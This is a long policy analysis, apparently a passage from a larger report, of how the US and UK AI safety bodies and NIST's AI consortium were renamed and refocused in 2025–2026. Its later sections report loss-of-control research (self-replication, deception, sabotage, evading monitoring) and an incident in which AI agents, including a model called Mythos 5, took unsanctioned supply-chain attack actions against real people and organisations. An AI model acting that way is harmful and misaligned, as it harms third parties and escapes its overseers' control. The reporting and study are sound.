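Some of these deletions mean less than others. Red-teaming is no longer on the list, but the work continued. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) described an automated red-teaming system that the US centre had built to find attacks on AI agents. The term "security vulnerabilities", which is on the list, also covers much of the same work. Nothing on the 2026 list replaces fairness in this way, so an expert on discrimination in lending could perhaps apply under "psychometrics" or "economic analysis",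 but would have little reason to think NIST wanted that expertise. According to Smith, the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs.

NIST had to rewrite some of the agreement in any case, because in 2023 it had described the consortium as serving the priorities of Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had since repealed. When the consortium launched, NIST listed watermarking synthetic content among the order's priority actions that the consortium would support. NIST could reasonably drop that task once the order was repealed.

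The same explanation does not work for fairness, which NIST had another reason to study. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published months before Biden's order and still in effect in March 2025, treats fairness as one of the characteristics of a trustworthy system. On its old FAQ page, last updated on 5 June, NIST still said that the consortium would build a measurement science for "trustworthy and responsible AI". Anyone who relied on NIST's website would therefore have missed the change to the private agreement.

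### Where "ideological bias" came from

The new priority originated in the White House. In an executive order of 23 January 2025, Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The other half of the phrase had already appeared in the Republican Party's 2024 election platform, which promised to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" in place of Biden's order and what the party called its "radical left-wing ideas" (The National, 2026). BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms for bias, also used "human flourishing" in 2024, without that political meaning, to explain why it was joining the consortium.

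Conservative groups were also examining the consortium's vocabulary. On 7 March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organisation, filed a request for documents from the institute and its consortium that contained words such as "misinformation", "disinformation" or "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025). The request covered the period from the start of 2023 to the day of Trump's inauguration. Nothing connects it to the rewritten agreement, but it gave officials a practical reason to be careful about the words they used in documents.

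Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the president's directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners, and noted that NIST has long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics. Its scientists had reason to worry. Kyle had said in Munich a month earlier that deciding what counts as bias was not a job for government scientists, and NIST was now asking researchers to reduce the kind of bias on which the political parties disagree most.

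Researchers can partly measure a model's political slant by asking it matched questions about politicians of both parties and comparing the tone of the answers. Reducing the slant is harder because they need to know what a neutral answer would be, and people don't agree on one for many contested questions. Unfair treatment of groups raises a similar difficulty, but the law supplies at least part of the standard. For example, US statutes forbid lenders to reject applicants because of race or sex, while no comparable rule covers how a chatbot should describe a tax cut. Smith called the change short-sighted, under a headline that described AI bias as a matter of science, not ideology. That description is true of measuring bias but not of deciding how much to tolerate.

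NIST stopped using the phrase in its public descriptions of the consortium. When the agency relaunched the group in 2026, it cited Trump's January 2025 order as part of its authority but did not list reducing ideological bias among the group's aims.

### The consortium loses "safety" from its name

NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on 29 May 2026, almost a year after the US centre dropped "safety" from its own name. The White House had already called it "the NIST AI Consortium" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST had used the name in its March 2026 presentation. There, NIST also promised a "re-envisioned" consortium and said more than 290 organisations were under the agreement.

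The Action Plan describes the consortium's purpose with a shortened version of NIST's sentence from 2023. In the original, the consortium would find techniques and metrics to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". In the Action Plan, the same techniques and metrics were to promote "the development of AI". NIST (2026) restored the word "use" in its Federal Register notice in May, which refers to "the development and use of AI". The long opening about a "new measurement science" and "proven, scalable, and interoperable" techniques is nearly identical in all three documents. The scientific method is therefore the same on paper, but officials removed any statement of the qualities that the measurements are supposed to secure.

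By October NIST had changed the sentence again. In its invitation, it now refers to promoting "the development of super intelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people, and seeks expertise in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance". The US centre took a name containing "Super Intelligence" the same autumn. NIST seems to have replaced the term rather than started a new research programme, since the application form further down the page still has a question about what "AI expertise" an organisation can bring.

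It is difficult to judge how far the consortium's work changed in May. NIST said in its announcement that the consortium would continue "some" of its previous work while concentrating on measurement, innovation and adoption, and on promoting American technology. Two months later, in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST changed "some" to "much". Outsiders cannot check either description because, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the agency has never published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, despite promising in 2023 that its work would be "open and transparent". NIST also expected activities to "resume in earnest" only in August 2026, which suggests that not much had been happening.

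### The six task groups

The reorganised consortium works through six task groups, four of which work on methods that could serve almost any purpose. One group writes "zero drafts", early but thorough versions of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements, which NIST then gives to the private bodies that set standards. A second prepares templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. A third looks for gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation. The fourth helps build a tool kit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, for use in a NIST programme called ARIA. Of the six groups, this one could most easily cover the effects on people that the old consortium meant to study, although NIST's description does not mention fairness or discrimination.

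The fifth group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL. NIST runs it with IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the American intelligence services. Its members will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that analysts can use language models with confidence in intelligence work. These are real problems for analysts, but they differ from the problem facing a job applicant whom a model has marked down. Officials accepted the words "bias" and "misinformation" in this project, which protects the state's own analysts, even though the White House had told NIST in the Action Plan to remove "misinformation" from its Risk Management Framework.

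The sixth group covers chemical and biological security. NIST said it was "restarting" this group from the earlier consortium, so work on one of the gravest risks had lapsed. Officials under both presidents had treated chemical and biological weapons as a central concern, and this is the clearest case of a subject that remained a priority after the word "safety" was dropped.

One of the subjects removed in March 2025 may also have come back. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a short summary of the May notice, lists "Authenticating Digital Content" among areas where the consortium might work, along with law enforcement and forensic science, health care, energy and cybersecurity. None of the six groups has taken it up. The other areas listed suggest a narrower purpose than in 2023, closer to helping a court decide whether a video is genuine than to helping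 the public recognise synthetic images.

### What the contract controls

The agreement determines which projects the partners may carry out together and who may take part, whereas the name change itself requires nothing of researchers. Under the 2026 terms, a member organisation must name every person who contributes, even informally, and existing members must sign an amendment accepting the consortium's new direction. A university that joined in 2024 to work on fairness can sign and look for a place in one of the six groups, or it can leave.

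The amended agreement also restricts what members may say. NIST's FAQ provides a fixed paragraph that members may use to describe their part in the consortium, and says "any further public statements should not be made". The paragraph refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI" but does not include the word "safe". Members may repost news about NIST's AI work only if NIST published it first, and they must send drafts of any opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST does not say whether this rule covers all opinion articles or only those about the consortium. In 2024, NIST published a web page of members' own explanations of why they had joined, many of them about ethics and equity, but a member that wrote such a statement now would breach its agreement.

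Some control is reasonable because companies like to advertise a connection with a government laboratory, and NIST's paragraph makes clear that it does not endorse their products. But the same rules apply to charities and universities that might want to tell the public how the consortium's priorities have changed. Because NIST publishes so little about the consortium, its members are best placed to do so.

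The agreement governs only joint work with NIST, so members can still study discrimination or synthetic media in their own laboratories, with their own money. But they lose their way of getting that research into federal guidelines and draft standards, which companies often adopt even when no law requires it.

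## The United States, June 2025: from Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Donald Trump began to dismantle the Biden administration's AI policy on his first day back in office, but his officials took more than four months to decide what to do with the US AI Safety Institute. Its director left in the meantime, and press reports in February suggested that most of its staff would soon leave too. In late May, officials were planning a new name that still contained the word "safety". On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and his department listed six tasks for it.

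### Executive Order 14179

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other directives. The White House (2025) reported this to Congress in March, citing two laws on emergency powers. The revocation did not abolish the institute, which had only a loose legal connection to Biden's order. NIST had written in May 2024 that it established the institute "at the direction of President Biden", but three months later it wrote only that it had done so "following" the order.

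On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it American policy to keep and strengthen the country's "global AI dominance", with national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing as the aims. Its text is barely two pages long and includes the word "safe" once, in the title of the earlier order that Trump had just revoked.

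The order also created a procedure that could have ended the centre. Trump told his advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything the advisers found that might obstruct the new policy, as far as the law allowed. The centre's staff could not know how the reviewers would see its voluntary testing programme, though it was not an obvious obstacle to dominance and its work on weapons served one of the policy's stated aims.

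The same three advisers had 180 days, until late July, to write an AI action plan. Lutnick settled the centre's name and duties about seven weeks before the government had to set out its AI policy.

### The staffing crisis

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February. In a farewell post quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025), she called its mission "vital to the future of AI innovation", and "innovation" was a word the new administration liked. NIST also had no permanent director, because Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to run the private American National Standards Institute. The administration left the institute's staff out of the Paris summit, where Vice President Vance dismissed worries about safety.

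On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, about one in seven of its roughly 3,400 employees. Those people were on probation, which in American agencies usually lasts for the first year of employment. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was new, and Axios concluded that the cuts would leave it "gutted".

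The reported cuts are weak evidence that the administration was hostile to AI safety in particular. They would also have removed more than half the staff of NIST's programme for rebuilding the American semiconductor industry, including 67 percent of those working on research and development. Both the programme and the centre had hired many people recently, which left them exposed because Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, was choosing people across the government by how easily it could dismiss them.

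The centre's supporters defended it on grounds of competition and national security. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, quoted three of them. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks to save a trivial amount of money. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that closing the centre would do nothing to make American companies more competitive. None of the quoted remarks mentioned discrimination or privacy, although protecting individual rights was still part of the centre's published mission.

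NIST eventually dismissed far fewer people: 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them from the semiconductor offices. Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff, so the centre kept the researchers who ran its tests.

Lutnick had taken office in the week the threatened cuts became public. At his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier, he said NIST's scientists were among the greatest in the world and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge". He admired its voluntary standards for cybersecurity and wanted "a light-touch model like that in AI", with American standards that the rest of the world would follow. These remarks about standards, made in January before anyone had reported a plan to rename the centre, are the clearest early sign of the name he later chose.

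### The abandoned name

On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the change would come within days. Two people familiar with the matter gave Axios the name, and one had seen an early draft of the press release. In the draft, the centre had largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

If the report is accurate, officials were still willing to give the centre much the same work under a name that included "safety" four months after Trump's order, and almost three months after NIST had removed "AI safety" from the agreement with its research partners. Neither the order nor the review it set up had therefore made the word unacceptable. Someone dropped it between the draft and the announcement, and the Commerce Department has given no public reason. The report rests on anonymous sources, and the draft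 may have been one of several.

In the final name, the S stood for "Standards" instead of "Safety". Axios advised readers to look at NIST's funding, which it said would indicate the administration's priorities better than a name could. Trump had proposed cutting NIST's budget along with those of many other agencies.

### Lutnick's statement

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the change on the afternoon of 3 June. The headline of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" and uses the word "safety" only in the old name. In his own three-sentence statement, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation while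 ensuring that commercial AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive and a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day. In the same paragraph, Lutnick seemed both to free companies from national security standards and to hold them to those standards.

Lutnick did not contradict himself if he had two sets of rules in mind. He could object to officials who used national security as a pretext for controlling speech or business, and still want tests of whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons. But he did not say which rules were pretexts, and the centre had never imposed any rules. Its guidance was voluntary, and it could not block a model's release.

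Other parts of Lutnick's department had regulated AI in the name of national security. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* notes that in May 2025 the department rescinded the Biden administration's export restrictions on AI chips. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had also proposed a rule that would have required developers to report on their largest models. Lutnick may have meant either of these. They are better examples of regulation than anything the centre did, but they are not reasons to reform it.

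Republicans in Congress had been making the charge of censorship since 2024. They set it out at length in *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, which Senator Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee published in autumn 2025. The report came out after Lutnick's statement, so it cannot be his source, but it contains the same phrase. The committee wrote that the federal government had at times suppressed speech "under the guise of national security", and gave as examples the Sedition Acts of 1798 and 1918, under which courts convicted people for criticising the government or the war effort.

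Most of the report concerns CISA, the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks. The committee accused its officials of pressing social media companies to act against lawful posts that they considered misinformation. It then applied the same argument to NIST. Red-teaming traditionally meant attacking a computer system to find technical weaknesses. Biden's order extended the term to finding "harmful or discriminatory outputs" from AI systems, and the centre used this wider definition in its draft guidance on misuse. The committee argued that because leading companies had pledged to test their models, the government could use the definition to influence what those models were allowed to output. It concluded that NIST and the Biden administration "had begun to establish a censorship apparatus for AI".

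The committee was right that the Biden administration had widened the definition. But that is not enough to support its conclusion, because measuring whether a model produces discriminatory answers is different from making a company suppress them. The committee replies that officials can exert pressure without legal power, a practice Americans call "jawboning". This does happen. For example, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19. But Meta and Google both told the committee that they made their own decisions about content, and the committee was predicting what officials would have done when it wrote that an AI censorship regime "may have been only a matter of time".

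The new name did not satisfy Cruz's committee, which asked Congress for rules to keep the renamed centre, too, from restricting speech on the pretext of protecting people. Lutnick may have dropped "safety" to reassure people who associated the word with censorship, but some of them still distrusted the institution.

Lutnick's statement also said the centre would be "ensuring" that systems met national security standards, but none of the centre's six tasks gave it the power to require anything. He was more accurate in informal remarks at an awards dinner in Washington that evening. The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his description of the centre as "a place where people voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". Although his department had removed "Safety" from the centre's name a few hours earlier,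 he also told the guests that a company or customer might want to ask there, "Is this a safe model?", according to Deadline, as quoted by ETCentric. He added that the government would not regulate AI.

### The six tasks

The department said the centre would stay within NIST and serve as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. OpenAI had suggested something similar in March, in its response to the White House's call for ideas for the action plan. It proposed "reimagining" the centre as a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government", which would bring together experts on national security and economic competitiveness. OpenAI was also one of the two companies whose models the centre was testing under the agreements of August 2024, so a developer had helped to popularise the new role of the body that examined its products.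 A single contact point is convenient for government as well as for industry.

The table compares the six tasks with Raimondo's strategic vision of May 2024.

| Subject | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Six tasks, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Testing with developers' consent, under agreements signed from August 2024 | "Voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators | Kept |
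| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Covered as risks to public safety and national security | The stated focus of testing | Kept, and more prominent |
| Measurement and guidance | Metrics, testing methods and practices for AI safety | Guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with "security" in place of "safety" |
| Other agencies | National coordination on AI safety | Joint work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies | Kept, and more specific |
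| Individual rights | One of three kinds of risk, with public safety and national security | No mention | Dropped |
| Effects on society, human oversight | Part of the safety agenda | No mention | Dropped |
| Adversaries' AI | No separate task | Assessing its capabilities, its adoption, its security flaws and its use for foreign influence | Added |
| Foreign rules and standards | Cooperation with other countries on AI safety | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American "dominance" of standards | Added |

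The entries marked "kept" cover most of what the centre's researchers had been doing. By the end of 2024 they had tested biological, cyber and software abilities and the strength of safeguards, a narrower range of work than Raimondo had envisioned. A researcher who had spent 2024 measuring whether a chatbot could help write malicious code could do the same job under the new list.

The dropped subjects had received less of the centre's time, though Kelly had taken at least one of them seriously. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she emphasised watermarking in March 2024 as a way for people to tell synthetic content from real. The six tasks do not include watermarking. Nothing in them forbids work on discrimination or human oversight, but a director with a small staff would find it hard to justify work that no task covers.

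Two of the centre's six tasks deal with foreign AI. One is to compare American systems with those of adversaries and assess "the state of international AI competition", which is closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing. The other is to assess dangers to people who use adversaries' systems, including "backdoors", hidden features that let someone bypass a system's normal protections. A hospital that runs a foreign model on its own computers has good reason to want a test for backdoors, but few hospitals could do one themselves.

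That second task also covers "malign foreign influence", so the centre may still examine what a model says. It could study a Chinese chatbot that repeats its government's version of history, whereas the administration regarded similar work on American chatbots as the start of censorship. The distinction has some legal logic, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects Americans' speech against their own government. Cruz's committee criticised CISA partly for ignoring the difference between foreign and domestic sources. But both kinds of study would use much the same methods, because researchers must decide what counts as a slanted answer.

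Of the centre's new tasks, opposing foreign regulation changes its role the most. In 2024 the centre had planned to work with similar institutes abroad on the science of safety. It now had to represent American interests against other governments' rules, possibly including rules adopted for safety reasons. Its diplomacy had already involved some commercial interests under Kelly, when it talked to allies about fair conditions for companies that operate internationally. But a laboratory asked to ensure its country's dominance in standards will find it harder to persuade foreigners that its measurements are neutral. Its tests may be just as good technically, but they are useful abroad only to the extent that foreigners trust them.

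### "Demonstrable risks"

The department's description of testing limits the centre's evaluations to capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". Among those risks, the centre should focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

The department did not define "demonstrable". The most natural meaning is that testers can show the risk in an experiment. For example, they can give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether it writes a working attack, or run human uplift studies of the kind the UK institute used. The word can hardly mean that the harm must already have happened, because testers check whether a model can help with chemical weapons in order to find the danger before anyone exploits it.

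On this reading, bias falls outside the task because it is not usually a national security risk, not because of the word "demonstrable". Researchers can demonstrate discrimination quite easily by comparing a recruitment program's decisions on matched applications from men and women.

Loss of control presents the opposite problem, because it would certainly threaten national security but researchers cannot stage the whole event in a laboratory. They can demonstrate some of the abilities that might lead to it, for example by testing whether a model deceives its operators or evades monitoring. The department's wording allows these tests, since "such as" makes its three examples a partial list. A director could therefore study loss of control, or cite its absence from the list as a reason not to. Peter Kyle had been clearer in Munich, where he named AI that undermines human control as a research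 subject of the UK institute.

The phrase most clearly excludes slow effects on society, such as a loss of trust in institutions. These may become visible only after millions of people have used a technology for years, and even then researchers struggle to separate the effects of AI from other changes.

There is a reasonable case for the restriction. NIST is a measurement agency, and the possible harms from AI are practically endless, so a small staff does well to concentrate on those it can measure. Results that other laboratories can reproduce are also harder for politicians to dismiss as speculation. But a risk may be impossible to demonstrate only because nobody has yet built a good test for it. In 2024 NIST named underdeveloped methods of testing and validation among the main obstacles to AI safety. If the centre takes only demonstrated risks seriously, it may neglect the research needed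 to demonstrate others.

The department required less evidence to begin investigating foreign systems. It asked the centre to assess "potential security vulnerabilities" in adversaries' AI and "the possibility of backdoors", so a suspicion is enough, whereas testing under agreements with developers should concentrate on what evaluators can demonstrate. Some difference is defensible, because an adversary may hide a flaw deliberately and will not answer questions about it. But an accidental flaw in a widely used American model could do just as much damage, and under the six tasks the centre has less reason to look for unproven flaws of that kind.

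### New priorities or the same mission?

Commentators disagreed about whether the centre had changed much. ARI welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted Carson, who saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson approved of the focus on security flaws and model evaluation, and said the challenge now was to give the centre enough money and authority. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also described its primary role as "more or less the same", but said the new name showed a move away from safety towards rapid development.

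ARI had its own reasons to stress continuity. It had campaigned against the February cuts, so the centre's survival was a success for it. It also told readers that NIST's work on evaluating frontier AI had begun in Trump's first term, and that his budget proposal maintained funding for AI research. Both points gave Republicans a reason to regard the centre as theirs. Carson was addressing lawmakers who would decide whether to fund the centre, though that does not make him wrong.

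A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, took the opposite view. They described two competing visions of AI governance. One emphasises long-term risks and public accountability, and the other puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. They thought the Safety Institute belonged to the first vision and the new Center was moving towards the second. Their main evidence was Lutnick's statement and its resemblance to what OpenAI had requested. They accepted that security is easier to measure than safety, but thought it might be too narrow, because safety implies a wider commitment to reduce harm.

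They also analysed the 10,068 public comments the White House received on its action plan. Of the submissions from large technology companies, 41 percent favoured accelerating AI development, while nearly 94 percent of civil society responses focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The figures show that the organisations that responded had different concerns, but they are weaker evidence of what the public wanted, because respondents chose to take part and civil society groups do not speak for everyone. The comments were about AI policy as a whole, and the White House collected them before Lutnick announced the new name.

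Carvão had been milder the day after the announcement, when he wrote that the centre would retain some of its core objectives, called its emphasis on standards reassuring and ended by asking whether security would be "enough for a safe future". The centre's six tasks had not changed by July, but Congress had debated a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, which the Senate removed from a budget bill shortly before the second article appeared. Carvão and his co-authors cited the proposal as further evidence of a preference for speed over scrutiny. It is fair evidence about the politics of the moment but weak evidence about the centre's work.

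The comparison with the 2024 vision supports Carson if "core mission" means testing advanced models for serious dangers with their developers' consent. All the elements of that work survived, and the testing continued. NIST reported in September 2025 that the centre was still testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems with the UK institute, and by May 2026 it had announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Fortune (2026).

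Carson's description does not cover the rest of the table. The centre no longer mentioned risks to individual rights, which it had promised to reduce, and it now had instructions to resist foreign regulation, whereas before it had sought international cooperation on safety. These are changes of purpose, and Carvão and colleagues were right to treat them as more than changes of wording. But they overstated the contrast by relying on the old centre's mission statement to describe it, since its tests had dealt mostly with security. They also warned of an agenda of "no regulation", although the centre had never been a regulator under either name.

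Carson wanted Congress to give the centre sufficient resources and authority, while Carvão wanted lawmakers to hear from a wider range of people, then establish the centre permanently and write its mission into law. Until the mission was in law, Lutnick or any later secretary could replace it again by press release.

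## What the UK institute worked on under its new name

The UK institute had no more legal protection than the US centre, so the only assurance that its work would not change was Peter Kyle's promise in February 2025. The institute has since published about 70 blog posts, a research agenda and a long report on its test results. These show that its researchers kept their main lines of testing and added several new ones, including some that have little to do with security.

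### The research agenda of May 2025

Less than three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute set out its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. It named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (chiefly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Three more teams worked on remedies, which the agenda calls safeguards, control and alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, so that the systems do not attempt harm.

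The table compares these areas with the institute's work before February 2025. The last column uses the engineers' definition of security, which requires that somebody intend the harm.

| Area | Before the renaming | Since the renaming | Security in the engineers' sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests of models, with first results in May 2024 | More than 80 automated tests by May 2025, then simulated attacks on whole networks | Yes |
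| Chemistry and biology | Tests of models, with first results in May 2024 | Continued, with laboratory checks of models' instructions | Yes |
| Criminal misuse | No separate team | New team on fraud, other crime and child sexual abuse images | Yes |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get round them | Continued, with automated attacks | Yes |
| Autonomous systems | Tests of models' ability to act alone | Tests of self-replication and sabotage | Mostly not |
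| Control and alignment | Sketches of safety arguments, from August 2024 | Separate teams, and a grant fund for alignment | No |
| Human influence | A survey on human-like chatbots | Studies of persuasion and emotional reliance | Partly |
| Societal resilience | A call for grant applications, October 2024 | New research team | Mostly not |

Four of the agenda's nine areas clearly concern security. A fifth, human influence, only partly does, because it includes both deliberate harm, such as a propagandist using a chatbot to mislead voters, and harm that nobody need intend, such as a lonely person coming to depend on one. The other four mostly concern accidents, side effects, or AI systems that cause harm without anyone telling them to.

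Counting research areas does not measure money or staff. The public record also probably understates the share of security work, because the institute had reason to withhold sensitive research but not work such as a survey about chatbots. It left the details of its dual-use science out of the agenda and wrote that the work was too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and objectives.

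The agenda also gives two versions of the rule for choosing subjects. In one paragraph the institute considers risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and in another it concentrates on risks that could do both. Discrimination by a system that thousands of employers use could be severe and widespread, so bias might qualify under the first version but would rarely qualify under the second. In practice staff have followed the looser version, since they study emotional reliance on chatbots, which poses little threat to national security. The rule therefore does not explain why bias is missing from the list.

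### Was there any bias research to drop?

Between February 2024 and the renaming, AISI published 25 blog posts. They cover its progress, agreements with other countries, software for testers, joint evaluations with the US, and methods for arguing that a system is safe. None of their titles or summaries mentions bias, discrimination or fairness.

That is good evidence that the institute had no regular programme of bias evaluations, but it does not prove that the institute never tested for bias. In a post of 9 February 2024 on its approach to evaluations, the institute described some "recent demonstrations" of its work. These could have included a bias test, since societal impacts was then one of its four testing areas. If they did, the institute did not make that test the subject of a later post.

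The institute came closest to a larger commitment with a grant scheme for research on "systemic AI safety", which it opened in October 2024 and which offered up to £200,000 per project. The scheme had invited applicants to study how AI might reinforce social biases. The institute kept the scheme after the renaming and announced 20 winners on 3 April 2025, under the title "Strengthening AI resilience".

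No post since then has announced a bias evaluation either. The agenda mentions differences between groups of people once, in an experiment in which humans and a chatbot try to deceive each other in conversation. Researchers wanted to know whether some groups are easier for AI to deceive, which is a different question from whether a system treats people unfairly.

What the institute gave up was thus mainly the prospect of bias research.

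### Cyberattacks, biology and crime

The best evidence that the AI Security Institute continued its earlier work is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which brought together two years of results in December 2025. The report covers more than 30 advanced models, without naming them or their developers. Its graphs continue without a break across February 2025, when the institute changed its name, which suggests that it did not replace its tests at that point.

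Models improved quickly in every area. In early 2024, they completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. By late 2025, they completed half on average, and one model had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

For biology and chemistry, researchers wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. By 2025 the best models beat the experts' score by up to 60 percent. To test whether models could help people with practical work, the institute also ran a human uplift study, in which people without scientific training wrote instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan,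 compared with people who had only the internet (the 95 percent range was probably about 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible plan does not guarantee a successful experiment, and the institute confirmed only selected plans in a real laboratory.

Safeguards improved too, though unevenly. Experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

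Cyber research became more prominent in 2026. AISI published separate evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. It also compared downloadable models with the leading closed ones. The downloadable models were six to ten months behind in cyber skills through most of 2025, and four to seven months behind by July 2026. The gap matters for security because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run on their own computers.

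The criminal misuse team, which Kyle had announced with the new name, first tested whether models would answer requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from an employer without the auditors noticing. Its researchers wrote the requests with other parts of government, reworded them many times and put them to a range of models. Another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the test used only text and single questions, and that it did not measure whether a criminal would find the answers useful. In early 2026 the team published a more demanding approach, which measures how much models can assist in three complex cases of fraud and cybercrime.

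### Loss of control and the Alignment Project

The institute expanded its work on loss of control, which some early readers of the press release had expected it to drop. In the agenda, staff described 50 tasks that test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without permission. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests use simplified tasks in controlled conditions, and by December 2025 the institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate on its own initiative. The institute also studies how well people can oversee AI systems, and whether oversight will become harder as the systems improve.

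Recruiters described this work in much the same terms researchers had used before the renaming. According to the advertisement *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, the institute's red team consists of a misuse team and an alignment team. The alignment team focuses on "loss of control risks", such as a model that deceives its developers, sabotages research or tries to copy itself off the company's computers.

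The institute also pays outsiders to work on the problem through the Alignment Project, which opened with £15 million for researchers anywhere in the world, in universities, start-ups, charities or independent teams. According to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, applicants could address either how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, or how to design systems that do not try. Suitable fields ranged from cryptography to cognitive science.

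Both questions refer to actions that pose risks to "collective security". In diplomacy, that phrase normally means an agreement between states to defend one another, but here it seems to mean little more than people's safety. This wording allowed an institute named for security to fund research that most specialists would call AI safety. By February 2026, new partners had joined, the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute had chosen its first 60 projects. By comparison, the 20 grants for systemic safety cost at most £4 million in total if every winner kept to the limit.

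In 2026 the institute had a serious accident during a routine cyber evaluation, when AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. By then it had tightened the security of its testing systems, though it said that work remained. It had also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

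This accident is hard to classify under the old distinction between safety and security. The researchers were doing security work, since they were measuring how useful a model would be to an attacker. But no person intended the attack that followed, so an engineer would call it a failure of safety. Part of the remedy was better security for the test environment. An institute concerned only with hostile people would have had no reason to ask, as this one did in October, why the model had behaved that way.

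By the end of the year, the institute's most prominent warning was about loss of control. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. In the letter, which *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes at length, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and told MPs the next day that humans must always keep control of AI.

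### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The institute has expanded its work on ordinary users, which is less closely related to security. Before the renaming, it had published one blog post under the heading "Human Influence", about whether people want AI to be more human-like. It has since published four more, on persuasion, voters, chatbots that flatter their users, and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

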